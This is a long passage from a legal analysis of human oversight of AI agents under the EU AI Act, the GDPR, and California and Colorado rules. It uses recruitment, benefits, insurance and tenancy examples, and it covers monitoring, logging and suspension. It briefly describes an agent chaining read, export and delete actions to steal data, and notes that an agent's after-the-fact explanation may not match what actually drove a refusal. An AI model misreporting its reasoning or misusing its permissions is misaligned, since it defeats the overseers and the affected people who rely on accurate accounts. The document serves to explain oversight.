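Article 26(2) still requires the overseer of a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training, and this more specific rule should prevail over Article 4. A retailer that offered its overseer an optional online course would meet Article 4 but could easily fail Article 26(2). The softening of Article 4 makes a bigger difference for agents outside the high-risk category, such as one that issues refunds, because Article 4 is the Act's only rule on what the people in charge of them have to know.

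### An overseer for the recruitment agent

Suppose the retailer names a senior recruiter at head office as overseer of the agent that fills its branch vacancies. The table sets out what she would need from each firm under Article 14(4) and Article 26(2).

| The overseer must be able to | The supplier provides | The retailer arranges |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the agent and notice faults | Known weaknesses, accuracy figures, a readable record of what the agent did | Training before first use and after major updates |
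| Stay aware of automation bias | Warnings and, ideally, a test mode with planted errors | Exercises, and enough time to disagree with the agent |
| Interpret the output | The main reasons for each candidate's ranking | Someone who knows the jobs and employment law |
| Override or reverse a result | Controls to restore a candidate or hold a letter | Authority to do so without a manager's consent |
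| Stop the agent | A stop function | Permission on her account, and a plan for half-finished runs |

The overseer's first task is to learn what the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues list the usual actions of a recruitment agent: screening and ranking CVs, scheduling interviews, drafting rejections and sometimes holding a first screening chat. Each can go wrong in a different way, so an overseer who has only learned to read the ranking would miss a chat in which the agent discouraged someone from applying.

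She should then read the instructions for use with the branch vacancies in mind. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. If the supplier tested the agent mainly on office jobs, she has grounds to ask for further tests before the agent sifts applications for shop work.

The retailer can test the overseer before the agent goes live. It might prepare forty invented applications and have the test version misread the working hours in three of them and lower the scores of two others because of a parental-leave gap. If she finds only one of the five errors, she needs more training or a better interface, and the retailer has learned this without harming an applicant.

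The arrangement is most likely to fail because the overseer has too little time. In the earlier example, the agent read two hundred CVs and wrote to thirty people. At five minutes per CV, she could check those thirty in two and a half hours. But the people who may have lost out unfairly are the other 170, and checking their CVs would take a little over 14 hours, nearly two working days for a single vacancy round. At one minute per CV, it would take just under three hours, but a minute is only enough to catch a misread availability, and probably not a subtly unfair comparison.

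The retailer could have the overseer read a random sample of 24 rejected applications, which takes two hours, plus every case that the agent marked as uncertain. This is a sensible plan, and Article 14 does not rule it out, since it requires prior approval only for biometric matches. But the plan would breach Article 26(1) if the supplier's instructions required a person to confirm every rejection. The retailer would then have to provide the staff time to do that or choose a product with different instructions.

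The retailer should put her authority in writing and tell the branch managers about it. She needs to be able to hold the letters, restore a candidate and halt a run on her own judgement, and a deputy needs the same rights when she is on leave. Judging her performance on how quickly the branches fill their posts would be unwise, because that would give her a personal reason to let the agent carry on.

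If the supplier replaces the underlying model, what the overseer learned about the agent's weaknesses may no longer be true. The instructions must describe any maintenance needed, including software updates, and any changes to the system's performance that the provider planned in advance. The retailer should repeat the test with the invented applications after each major update, and keep the agent from sending rejections until the overseer has passed it.

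## Monitoring, logs and suspension under the EU AI Act

Article 26(5) and (6) of the AI Act require the deployer of a high-risk system to monitor it, suspend its use if it may present a risk, report serious incidents and keep its logs. These duties fall on the organisation, though the overseer will usually notice a problem first.

An imaginary regional benefits office uses an agent to process housing benefit claims, a high-risk use under Annex III. The agent reads each claim, checks the claimant's income through another company's data service, decides the claim and sends a letter. It works from six in the evening until eight in the morning, when the caseworkers are at home. It handles 20 claims an hour, or 280 a night, and normally rejects about 40 a night.

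One Tuesday evening the data service changes the format of its replies, and the agent starts to read a missing payslip as undeclared income. By Wednesday morning it has rejected 140 claims, about 100 of them from people who qualify for the benefit. Nothing has crashed, and the refusal letters people have received all look normal.

### How often to look

Deployers must monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use". The Act sets no interval and does not require anyone to watch at night, whereas EU rules on algorithmic trading require monitoring in real time. How often a deployer checks the system therefore depends largely on the supplier's instructions.

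If the instructions call for a check of the rejection rate every Monday, the office will find the fault after six nights and about 600 wrong refusals. A check every morning would reveal it after one night. An automatic alert set to go off at twice the usual rejection rate could reveal it within a couple of hours.

The office could argue that a weekly check was enough because it followed the instructions. A regulator might reply that monitoring should be based on the instructions but is not limited to them, especially if the office chose to run the agent overnight and the supplier had assumed daytime use. But an office that did everything its supplier asked would have a good defence, and the regulator would have a stronger case against the supplier.

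Providers must also collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, under Article 72 (European Commission, *Article 72*). Some of this data comes from deployers, who must inform the provider "where relevant". If thirty offices use the same benefits agent, the provider can compare their rejection rates and warn all of them after one office reports a sudden rise.

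Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page extends this to other devices and software, which would include the data service. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans, three months before the duties begin for the uses in Annex III. Until it does, deployers will not know what data their suppliers are likely to ask for.

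### When to suspend the agent

If a deployer has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk when used according to its instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) "without undue delay". It must also suspend use of the system.

The European Commission's *Article 79* page defines a risk using the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under that regulation, a product presents a risk if it could harm protected interests more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. The AI Act counts only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It sets no numerical threshold, but a hundred wrong refusals of housing benefit would very likely qualify, while a single one probably would not, since caseworkers make mistakes too.

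"Reason to consider" requires less than certainty, and the test seems to be objective. For providers, Article 20 uses the phrase "consider or have reason to consider", which implies that a firm can have reason to consider something it has not considered. The benefits office could not escape the duty by looking at the rejection rate and failing to draw the obvious conclusion.

It is less clear when an office has reason to consider the risk if its monitoring software sends an alert at 11 p.m. and nobody reads it until 8:30 a.m. It could be when the alert is sent or when somebody reads it. The earlier time would treat the office more harshly than one that installed no alert, although the office without an alert may have breached its duty to monitor. An office can avoid the problem by having the alert pause the agent automatically, which the Act allows.

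"Without undue delay" applies to informing the provider and the authority, and the Act also gives no separate time limit for suspension. The office should stop the agent before writing to the authority, since it would make little sense to send the notice and let the agent continue.

The duty to suspend is also limited to risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions. If the office had connected the agent to a data source that the supplier had forbidden, the duty would not literally apply. The office would still have to stop, because Article 26(1) requires it to use the system as instructed.

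Suspending an agent creates a lot of work for an office that relies on it. At 15 minutes a claim, caseworkers would need 70 hours to process one night's claims, which is a day's work for about nine people. The delay would also hurt claimants who need the money for rent. An overseer who sees an odd rejection rate but does not know the cause therefore has a reason to wait, and the Act does not specify how much evidence she may wait for before suspending the agent.

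The Act does not provide for partial suspension. If the same agent also answers claimants' questions, a literal reading would require the office to stop that too. The Act also does not specify when the office may restart the agent, but the office would presumably have to wait until the supplier had fixed the fault and someone had tested the repair.

After the notice, the authority evaluates the system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority must order corrective action, withdrawal or recall, with a deadline of no more than 15 working days.

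### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident means that harm has already happened. The definition, in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
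- serious harm to property or the environment.

The overnight refusals may not meet this definition. Wrongly refusing housing benefit usually breaches national law, and the third category requires a breach of EU law. But if most of the payslips missing from the data service came from other EU countries, the refusals would mainly affect workers from those countries and might breach EU rules against discrimination. If a claimant became seriously ill because she could not pay for heating, the case might fall within the first category, because indirect harm counts.

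A key problem is that the "serious" threshold is hard to apply uniformly, according to *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024). The Commission had to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 and published a draft on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A final version does not seem to have appeared. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* concludes from the draft's examples that the Commission wants a broad reporting duty.

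A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The provider must also report the incident to the authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, it must do so as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and within 15 days at most. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

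These periods run from the day on which the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If a period starts when the deployer becomes aware, an office that waits a week before calling its supplier leaves the supplier only eight of its 15 days. If the office cannot reach the supplier, Article 73 applies to the office with the necessary changes, so the office would presumably have to meet the deadlines itself.

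The provider must then investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This rule is easy to break with an agent, because developers naturally react by rewriting its instructions right away. The provider should save the old version and notify the authorities before repairing anything.

The table summarises the deployer's duties, with the provider's report included because the deployer's knowledge can start its clock.

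| Step | What starts it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system | Using it | No interval in the Act |
| Send the provider performance data | "Where relevant" | No time limit |
| Inform provider or distributor, and authority, of a risk | "Reason to consider" that there may be one | Without undue delay |
| Suspend use | The same | No separate time limit |
| Inform provider, then the others, of a serious incident | Identifying the incident | Immediately |
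| Provider reports to the authority | A likely causal link | Immediately, and within 15, 10 or 2 days |
| Keep the logs | The system generates them | At least six months |

Article 26(5) does not require the office to contact the 100 people whose claims the agent wrongly refused. Any duty to correct the decisions has to come from other laws.

### Which logs the deployer must keep

Logs are a system's automatic records of events. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs, "to the extent such logs are under their control", for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. An appeal against a benefit refusal can take longer than six months, so a benefits office should probably keep its logs for longer.

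The provider decides what a system logs, but Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the times of each use and the people who verified a match. The Act has no such list for benefits or recruitment agents.

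To find out why its agent refused so many claims, the office will need records from several companies. The agent's log is probably stored on the supplier's servers. If the office can download it, it is reasonable to say that the log is under the office's control. If the office can only view the last 30 days on a screen, its control is doubtful.

The data service keeps a record of the agent's requests and the replies, which would show the change of format. But the data company's software generates this record, so it is not a log of the high-risk system, and the office does not control it. The maker of the underlying model may also have a record of the text that the model received and produced.

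*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in general terms. A supervisor may see only the final output when the decisive event happened earlier, in a tool call or another firm's service, and another company may control the logs she needs. The paper reports discussions among 30 experts at a workshop in Valencia, so it offers informed opinion and does not measure how often this happens.

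Article 25(4) helps a little, because the written agreement it requires between a provider and its suppliers also covers suppliers of tools and services. The agent's provider could use that agreement to obtain records from the data company. However, the agreement gives the office no rights, and there may be no agreement if the office connected the data service itself. An authority can demand access to logs that the provider controls, but that does not help an overseer who needs them on Wednesday morning.

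The office can solve much of this in its purchase contract. The contract could give the office the right to export the full log and require the agent to copy each reply from an outside service into that log. The office's own records would then include the reply that lacked a payslip.

### Records of each action

A log can record only the outcome of each claim, or every step that the agent took to reach it. Henri Sirkkavaara argues for recording every step in *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum. His example is an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each action looks harmless in a test, but together they are a common way to steal data, and testing the model beforehand would not reveal the sequence.

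He therefore wants software to assess each consequential action as the agent attempts it, and to allow it, block it or refer it to a person. The software would record the reason for each decision and how uncertain its assessment was. A risk score of 0.4 is much more informative if the true value probably lies between 0.35 and 0.45 than if it could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85. Each record would also contain a code calculated from the previous one, so that later tampering could be detected.

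Sirkkavaara develops a logging tool, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He also treats Article 14 as a duty on deployers, although it binds providers. Article 12 supports his argument better. In the benefits case, a log of outcomes would show that refusals rose on Tuesday night, while a log of actions would show that they rose after the data service's replies changed. Without the log of actions, the overseer could not tell whether the agent had malfunctioned or had received an unusual batch of claims. Article 12 does not expressly require a record of every action, but it seems unlikely that an agent could meet it without recording the important ones.

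Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace its drift, meaning changes in its behaviour while it is in use. The European Commission has not settled the matter. In spring 2026 it confirmed that the Act's rules apply to agents but called its thinking about them "only preliminary".

Remy Wehrung objected on the forum that the more important question is why someone gave the agent permission to read, export and delete data. He also warned that a monitoring tool nobody can inspect only moves the problem. He argued that checking every action would amount to permanent suspicion, since regulators do not review every keystroke of bank employees. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction automatically and pass only a few to staff.

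Wehrung is right about permissions in the data theft example, where removing one permission would prevent the harm. Restricting permissions would not have helped the benefits office, because its agent needed income data to do its job.

The main drawback of detailed records is the loss of privacy. If the benefits agent makes 12 tool calls per claim, it produces 3,360 records a night and more than 600,000 in six months. Many of them would contain claimants' incomes, rents and family circumstances. No caseworker could read them all, so they are useful only if software searches them or someone consults them after a complaint. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, since the records that make a system accountable can become a form of surveillance.

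They suggest restricting access to the records by role, disclosing only the parts a reviewer needs, and setting different retention periods for routine data and evidence. For example, the benefits office could keep a short entry with the time, tool and result of every action, and store the full content separately for caseworkers who handle appeals. The short entries alone might have been enough to find the fault.

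### Banks and insurers

If EU financial services law regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution fulfils the "monitoring obligation" in Article 26(5) by complying with that law. A bank therefore does not have to run two monitoring systems for the same credit-scoring agent. The institution also keeps its AI logs as part of the documents that financial law requires.

The scope of the rule is uncertain because the paragraph it refers to contains duties to suspend and report as well as the duty to monitor. If "monitoring obligation" means the whole paragraph, a bank would not have to suspend a faulty agent under the AI Act. The term more naturally covers only monitoring, since informing an authority and stopping a system are different acts. A cautious bank would therefore suspend and report like any other organisation.

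The rule also depends on the type of deployer and does not mention the agent's task. A bank could apparently rely on it for a recruitment agent, even though banking governance rules were written with little thought for job applicants.

According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, financial firms report major IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on IT risk in finance. Only incidents that involve fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals, also require a report under the AI Act.

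### Who enforces the duties

National authorities enforce the rules on high-risk systems, with advice and support from the EU level (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, financial supervisors normally cover financial institutions, but only where the AI system is directly connected with their financial services. A different authority would therefore probably deal with the bank's recruitment agent. Data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, cover law enforcement, migration and justice. Each member state chooses which authority covers recruitment and public benefits.

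Many states were slow to appoint their authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but in April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page named a national contact point for only eight of the 27 states, and three of those appointments were not final. The list has probably grown since. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement, including a claimant whose benefit the agent refused, can complain to an authority.

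A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (*Article 99*). For a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, which is €600,000 for a firm with a turnover of €20 million. This year's amendments extended this lower limit to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

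These fines are upper limits. When setting one, the authority must consider how long the breach lasted, how many people it affected, whether the firm was negligent and what the firm did to reduce the harm. The authority must also consider how it learned of the breach, in particular whether the firm reported it. A firm that promptly stops its agent and reports the fault should therefore pay less than one that waits for complaints.

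The benefits office might pay nothing, because each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

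## When a person's part in a decision counts in law

The AI Act's duties depend on what a system is for, so they apply to a deployer no matter how large a part its staff play in decisions. Several other laws apply only if the machine played a large enough part in a decision, or a person played too small a part. Under these laws, firms have a strong incentive to show that a person made the decision.

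The laws differ in how much the person must do for their part to count. Suppose, for example, that the retailer recruits in Europe, California and Colorado, and its recruitment agent takes twenty steps on each application. Among other things, it reads the applicant's available hours from the CV, estimates the journey to the branch and checks a reference, and it ends by recommending refusal and drafting the letter. A senior recruiter sees the applicant's name, a three-line summary and the recommendation. She is free to disagree, but she signs 60 letters in ten minutes.

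### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. One example in the recitals is online recruiting without any human intervention.

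Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a firm cannot escape Article 22 just by having an employee click a button, even though the article refers to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The human oversight must be meaningful and more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

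The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had examined the signs of fraud before acting, and a lower court had accepted this two years earlier. The appeal court found that the staff's part was little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers beforehand. A firm that relies on human involvement should therefore expect to have to prove it.

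The Court of Justice also extended Article 22 in December 2023, in case C-634/21 on the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned that applicants would otherwise lack protection, since the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

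The retailer's recruiter would probably fail the guidelines' test. She has the authority to change the outcome, but she considers only three lines that the agent wrote, which is far from all the relevant data. She also signed all 60 letters, which resembles the pattern in the SCHUFA case. That alone proves little, because a careful recruiter would usually agree with an accurate agent, but the ten seconds she spent on each letter are better evidence.

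The SCHUFA ruling matters most if the software supplier runs the agent and sends the agent's recommendations to the retailer. The supplier might then be taking the decision before the recruiter sees anything. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a recommendation that the retailer both produces and uses, since one firm would hold all the information and the gap in protection would be smaller.

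### California's human involvement test

California's privacy agency has written a more explicit test into its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out the three things a reviewer must do or have for human involvement to exist:

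- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

All three are necessary. The retailer's recruiter has the authority and may well understand the recommendation, but she analyses only the agent's own summary. The retailer would therefore be using the technology without human involvement, and the regulations would apply.

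If the recruiter opened each CV and compared it with the post, the same agent would fall outside the rules. The test sets no minimum review time and no required rate of disagreement with the agent. The business makes the first assessment itself, and it has an obvious reason to conclude that its reviewers are thorough. An applicant who receives a refusal letter cannot tell whether the recruiter opened their CV.

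The regulations apply only to businesses that California's privacy law covers, which are those with annual revenue above roughly $28 million, those that process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, and those that earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no such thresholds and also covers non-profit organisations.

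### California's law on dismissals

Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", applies a separate test to discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, almost a year after he vetoed an earlier bill of the same name for being overly broad (Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025)). The vetoed bill would have covered virtually all employment decisions, including hiring (National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026)). The new act takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the date as 1 January, but that is when a companion law on layoff notices takes effect.

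The act forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated system when it disciplines or dismisses someone. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work and witness interviews (National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026)). If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

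Press accounts make the duty sound somewhat stricter. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that humans must provide their own evidence, but the act's wording also lets them check the data that the system used. That could be a weak check if the data is wrong. For example, if a time clock failed to register an employee's arrival, its records would support an agent's wrong finding that she was absent.

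This law does not cover hiring, so it does not apply to the recruiter's refusals. Suppose instead that the retailer uses an agent to review attendance. The agent goes through an employee's timecards and shift swaps in twenty steps, then recommends dismissing her for chronic absenteeism. If a manager signs after reading only the agent's summary, he has relied solely on the system, and the dismissal would very likely be unlawful. The summary cannot corroborate the recommendation, because the same agent produced both. If he checks her personnel file and finds that she was on protected leave, the retailer cannot lawfully use the recommendation.

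The act does not define "primarily relies". An employer might argue that a manager who skimmed the file relied mainly on his own judgement, and so needed no formal corroboration. An employer that corroborates every dismissal an agent recommends does not need to make this argument. The state's labour commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors can all enforce the act, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

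### Material influence in Colorado

Colorado's law applies to an automated system used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Under the statute's definition, quoted in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the system's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a negligible one) and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law can therefore cover a system even when a person makes the final decision. The trade association CCIA (2026) complained that this threshold is significantly lower than California's.

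The dispute is over how small a factor must be to count as de minimis. The Department of Law proposed two standards in August 2026. Under Standard 1, a factor would qualify only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It would not be enough that other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor would qualify if it was not substantial, which could be the case if independent information played a significantly larger role.

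Suppose a manager interviews an applicant, reads her references, watches her do a trial shift and also looks at a score from the agent. If the score carried a tenth of the weight in the decision, it would still count under Standard 1, but it could be de minimis under Standard 2.

The department chose Standard 2 in its interim draft of 6 October (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce). This brought Colorado closer to California's test, but the draft keeps a rebuttable presumption that California lacks (National Law Review, 2026, *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act*). Moore & Van Allen report that the state adopted final rules in November. The details below come from the October draft, so deployers should check them against the adopted text.

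The draft presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if all of the following are true:

- it limits the options, sets a threshold, or gives a rank, score, recommendation or similar inference about the person concerned;
- the decision-maker reviewed it, or it screened the information she saw;
- it is consistent with the outcome.

The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the output was a de minimis factor. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), relevant evidence includes whether the decision-maker independently analysed substantial primary evidence and had the expertise and authority to reach a different result. It also includes whether the deployer tells staff in internal documents to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the system processes data that a person could not reasonably review or replicate.

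The presumption is easy to trigger. In one of the draft's examples, a tool scores candidates for promotion, and the presumption applies even though the manager interviews all of them and reads their files (National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026)). The employer would then have to show that the interviews and files influenced the decision more than the score did.

The recruiter's 60 refusals would all meet the conditions, and the retailer would have almost no evidence to rebut the presumption. It would help if the recruiter read the CVs, but perhaps not enough with this agent. If some of its twenty steps compared the applicant with 200 others, or estimated journeys from live traffic data, the recruiter could not reasonably repeat them. The retailer would then have to show that she reached her own conclusion from the CV without needing those steps.

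Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool. The better the tool, the more often this happens. He also argues that the presumption removes a reason to pay for human review. At the hearing on 26 October, some participants wanted the test for cases where the tool and an independent reviewer agree to depend on reliance on the tool, while others supported the presumption (Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026)).

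A match between the output and the outcome does not prove influence, but a presumption only settles who has to produce the evidence. The applicant cannot know what the recruiter looked at, while the retailer can easily record it. The objection about incentives is weaker than it seems, because independent review is the main way to rebut the presumption. The objection is stronger for firms whose reviewers work carefully but keep no record of it.

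An agent can also fall outside the law because of what it does. The statute excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. Most of the recruitment agent's twenty steps fit that description, but its final recommendation does not. Because of the word "solely", that one step is enough to lose the exclusion.

The retailer could have the agent only summarise each CV, without making a recommendation. The law might then not apply, but if the summary leaves out that an applicant managed a shop for six years, the recruiter will probably still refuse her. Under the draft, an output may count as an influence on the decision if it screens what the decision-maker sees, but the exclusion for summaries applies at an earlier stage. A regulator would have to argue that leaving out important facts is screening and goes beyond summarising.

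Colorado also differs from the SCHUFA ruling on who is responsible. An employer that hires from a shortlist produced by a staffing company's tool is still the deployer and owes the duties, though it can contract for help. In Europe, a company that produces scores about people may itself be making the automated decision.

### Denials of health care

The Colorado law will seldom apply to health insurers, because it generally exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which covers health plans. Many states have rules on who may refuse to pay for treatment, and some of these are stricter about the person's part in the decision than any rule described so far.

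California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The act covers any "algorithm, or other software tool" as well as AI.

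Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". This ban could apply to an agent's recommendation even if a physician seriously considers it. A 2026 California law on treatment, Assembly Bill 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

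The best-known case of a nominal human decision in this field involved the insurer Cigna. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A simple system compared diagnoses with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for them and passed mismatches to a doctor, who could sign off on the denials in batches.

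Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that it reviewed claims only after treatment, so nobody went without care. That answers the charge that patients were denied treatment, but some still received the bill. It also does not show that a doctor considered their circumstances, since 1.2 seconds is too short to read a patient's history.

The case also shows why these laws should not depend on how sophisticated the software is. Crenshaw wants Colorado to confirm that tools applying fixed, human-made criteria are not covered, because they exercise no discretion. Cigna's system was such a tool, and the reported practice left nobody to notice when its criteria did not suit a patient.

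An insurer might replace such a list with an agent that takes twenty steps for each claim, including reading the doctor's notes and comparing them with clinical guidelines. The agent would probably catch some cases that a fixed list would miss. But California law would still require the physician who signs the agent's denials to look at the patient's history herself, and she could be tempted to rely on a well-written summary from the agent instead.

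### Three ways to sign a refusal

The retailer can change what its recruiter does before she signs without changing the agent. The table applies the three general tests to different procedures.

| What the recruiter does | GDPR | California's privacy regulations | Colorado's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the agent's summary and signs | Probably still an automated decision | No human involvement, so they apply | Presumed covered, with little to rebut it |
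| Sees the recommendation, then reads the CV and decides | Probably a human decision | Human involvement, so they do not apply | Presumed covered if she agrees, but open to rebuttal |
| Reads the CV and records her decision before seeing the recommendation | A human decision | They do not apply | The presumption probably does not arise |

The retailer has the clearest evidence of the recruiter's part in a decision if she records her own answer before seeing the agent's. The Department of Law listed this in the August version of Standard 1 as a way to rebut the presumption, and it would also have helped in a dispute like Uber's. It works only if the recruiter does not then change her answer to match the agent's. At five minutes per CV, the 60 refusals would take her five hours instead of ten minutes, which removes much of the benefit of the agent's recommendations.

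The recruiter's signature also covers only the applications she receives. If the agent had already turned away 110 other people at its sixth step because they could not work on Saturdays, nobody would have signed those refusals. Under the GDPR they would be solely automated, however carefully she read the remaining 60 applications.

Colorado's draft is more lenient about such cut-offs. Crenshaw reports that a hard limit can help to rebut the presumption if the employer applies it consistently, on the reasoning that the employer's rule determined the outcome. That reasoning holds if the agent applied the rule correctly. If the agent misread "Saturdays after ten" as "no Saturdays", the applicant met the employer's condition and was refused only because of the agent's mistake.

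## Review and appeal after an automated decision

An applicant whom an agent wrongly refuses may still get the decision changed if the law lets her ask a person to review it. Colorado's ADMT Act relies mainly on this kind of correction. It gives people the right to ask for review when a system has materially influenced a consequential decision against them.

### What the 2026 Act kept

The Colorado law of 2024 aimed to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and the state never implemented it. Besides the risk-management programmes and impact assessments, its replacement dropped the duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk (2026). A landlord would have had to look for faults in its software before they hurt anyone. Under the new Act it mostly has to answer for individual decisions afterwards. A deployer owes people four things:

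- a notice that it uses the technology, before it does so;
- a written explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome;
- on request, the personal data it used, and correction of any errors;
- an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The Act covers decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. However, the Colorado Department of Law stated in October that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq. A county benefits office in Colorado would have to offer appeals only if another law required it.

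BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that the Act has no general exception for decisions that a human has reviewed. A company would therefore still have to offer a second review even if a manager had approved every refusal that an agent recommended.

### What a refused applicant must be told

A property company might use an agent to handle tenancy applications. The agent reads each form, checks income and credit records, emails previous landlords, and accepts or refuses the applicant. In this example, it refuses a woman because a former landlord mentioned three noise complaints.

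The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, proposed on 11 August 2026, would require the company to tell her the decision, the principal reasons for it, and the parts that the agent and any human reviewer played in it. A reference to "internal standards" would be too vague. If the agent inferred that she would disturb her neighbours, the company would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it. It would also have to disclose any score the agent gave her.

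A person affected by an automated decision can also ask for all the personal data used in it, including everything about them that went into the system. The company must name each source. When an agent decides whom to email and which web pages to read, the company can do this only if its logs record every source the agent used.

Poor records also weaken the company's position when she disputes a fact. Under the draft, the company must correct data it got from someone else if she says the data is wrong and the company has nothing to support it. This would apply if its agent had not kept the former landlord's email.

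The draft adds that a deployer fails to comply if it cannot explain how the system influenced the decision. This requirement is hard to meet when the system is an agent. If a program uses a fixed formula, the deployer can identify which factor lowered an applicant's score the most, but an agent may weigh twenty pieces of text in a different order each time, and an explanation it writes afterwards may not match what led to the refusal. A company could reduce the problem by having the agent record its findings against fixed criteria as it works.

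Applicants need an explanation so that they know what to dispute. In a comment to the department, published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, graduate student Kerry Thornhill argued that an invitation to appeal is not enough unless people can identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. The woman in the example can ask her former landlord to withdraw a mistaken complaint only if she knows that the complaints counted against her.

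### What counts as meaningful human review

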